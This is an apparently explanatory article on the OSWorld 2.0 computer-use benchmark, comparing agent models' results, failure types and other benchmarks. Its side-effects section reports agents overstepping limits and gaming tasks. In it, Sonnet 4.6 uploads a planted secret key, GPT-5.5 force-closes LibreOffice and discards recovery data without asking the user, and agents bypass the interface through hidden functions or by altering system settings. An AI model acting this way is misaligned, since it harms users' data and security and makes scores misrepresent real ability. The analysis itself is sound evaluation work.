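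These labels describe what happened in a run but don't establish why it failed. One label marks a possible mismatch between the result and the recorded state, which could come from an expired session, a missing file or a scoring problem. It applied to about 40% of the runs by Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The label requires only that a mismatch plausibly contributed, so 40% isn't the benchmark's error rate, but it is high enough that an independent audit of OSWorld 2.0's failures would be worthwhile.

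### A correct click that arrives too late

In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up moves around the page and blocks the search results. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the Close button and sends a click, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click lands.

Suppose the button is 24 pixels wide and moves sideways at 100 pixels per second. A click aimed at its center misses by

distance = speed × delay.

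After 5 seconds, the click is 500 pixels off. To hit the button, the agent would have to act within 0.12 seconds of the screenshot, before the button moves 12 pixels. A model that locates the button perfectly in the screenshot still misses, so better accuracy on still images wouldn't help. The agent needs to see the screen more often, react faster or predict where the button will be.

Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 also completed the task, but it used the website's hidden functions to avoid the pop-up. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes some tasks of this kind as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, which is too strong for this task at least.

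GPT-5.5 passed three of the six tasks in which the screen changes continuously, the best result of the five models compared. It passed one of them, a browser game, by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. This shows programming skill but is little evidence of whether the model could have played the game from screenshots.

### Side effects and routes around the interface

OSWorld 2.0 runs up to eight side-effect checks on some tasks, covering exposed passwords or keys, damaged documents, a full disk, weakened security settings and programs left running. The results don't count toward the task score, so Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on a programming task even though it uploaded a planted secret key it had seen in the code.

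The designers also examined how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got their results. GPT-5.5 read hidden application data in 16 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 14. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, usually by changing the system's settings or software.

A user may be glad that an agent took a harmless shortcut, such as writing a script, but other shortcuts remove a protection. In one task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close, which could have closed other documents too. When LibreOffice offered to recover the files, the agent discarded the recovery data and confirmed the choice without asking the user. It earned a partial score of 0.75.

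An agent that reaches a checkout page through a hidden function also hasn't shown that it can use the page.

### Is clicking still an obstacle?

*OSWORLD 2.0* argues that basic control of the interface is no longer the main reason agents fail. The long runs partly support this, since an agent that can read a guideline, search an inbox, filter a bank account and submit a form over 493 turns can clearly use ordinary buttons and menus. Dong and colleagues' audit of older benchmarks also supports it, having traced few failures to acting on the wrong place or control.

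The designers also write that agents score lowest on tasks that depend on hidden or changing information. Their table of partial scores doesn't show this for Opus 4.7. A task can belong to several of these groups.

| What the task requires | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inferring information that nobody stated | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
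| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Responding to new messages | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D objects | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Acting on a continuously changing screen | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |

Opus 4.7 did worse on visual precision and media editing than on any of the first four groups. These averages don't show what caused each failure, so the designers also checked whether agents reached a particular difficulty and failed because of it. This check is better evidence for their claim than the averages are, but it doesn't show that the visual problems are small.

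In one video task, the agent had to cover every spider with black pixels. It chose a suitable tool and preserved the video's length, but at one point it covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left. In a puzzle task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly dragged pieces without completing the level.

The behavior labels show problems with seeing or locating things on the screen in 46% of Opus 4.7's runs, 53% of Sonnet 4.6's and 61% of MiniMax M3's. GPT-5.5 had them in only 20%, but this may be partly because it used the visible interface much less often and so rarely needed to click accurately.

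The designers' claim is therefore convincing for ordinary forms and menus. Precision and timing are still serious obstacles in design software, media editing and moving screens, and 45 of the 108 tasks require visual or spatial precision.

### Agents' Last Exam and MyPCBench

Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark, also tests long professional tasks, but agents can use commands, code and programming interfaces as well as the screen. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool. A high score is therefore better evidence of professional ability in general than of skill at using a desktop.

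OpenAI lists 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on that benchmark, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The three models rank in the same order on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop OSWorld 2.0, lists 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. The newer models' lower scores aren't evidence of a decline, because the benchmark versions may differ.

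MyPCBench gives the agent a computer filled with one person's files and records, and tests whether it can use them. Its tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 45.8 steps on MyPCBench and 253.3 on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that quickly finds the right personal information could do well on MyPCBench but still lose track of that information in a task more than five times as long.
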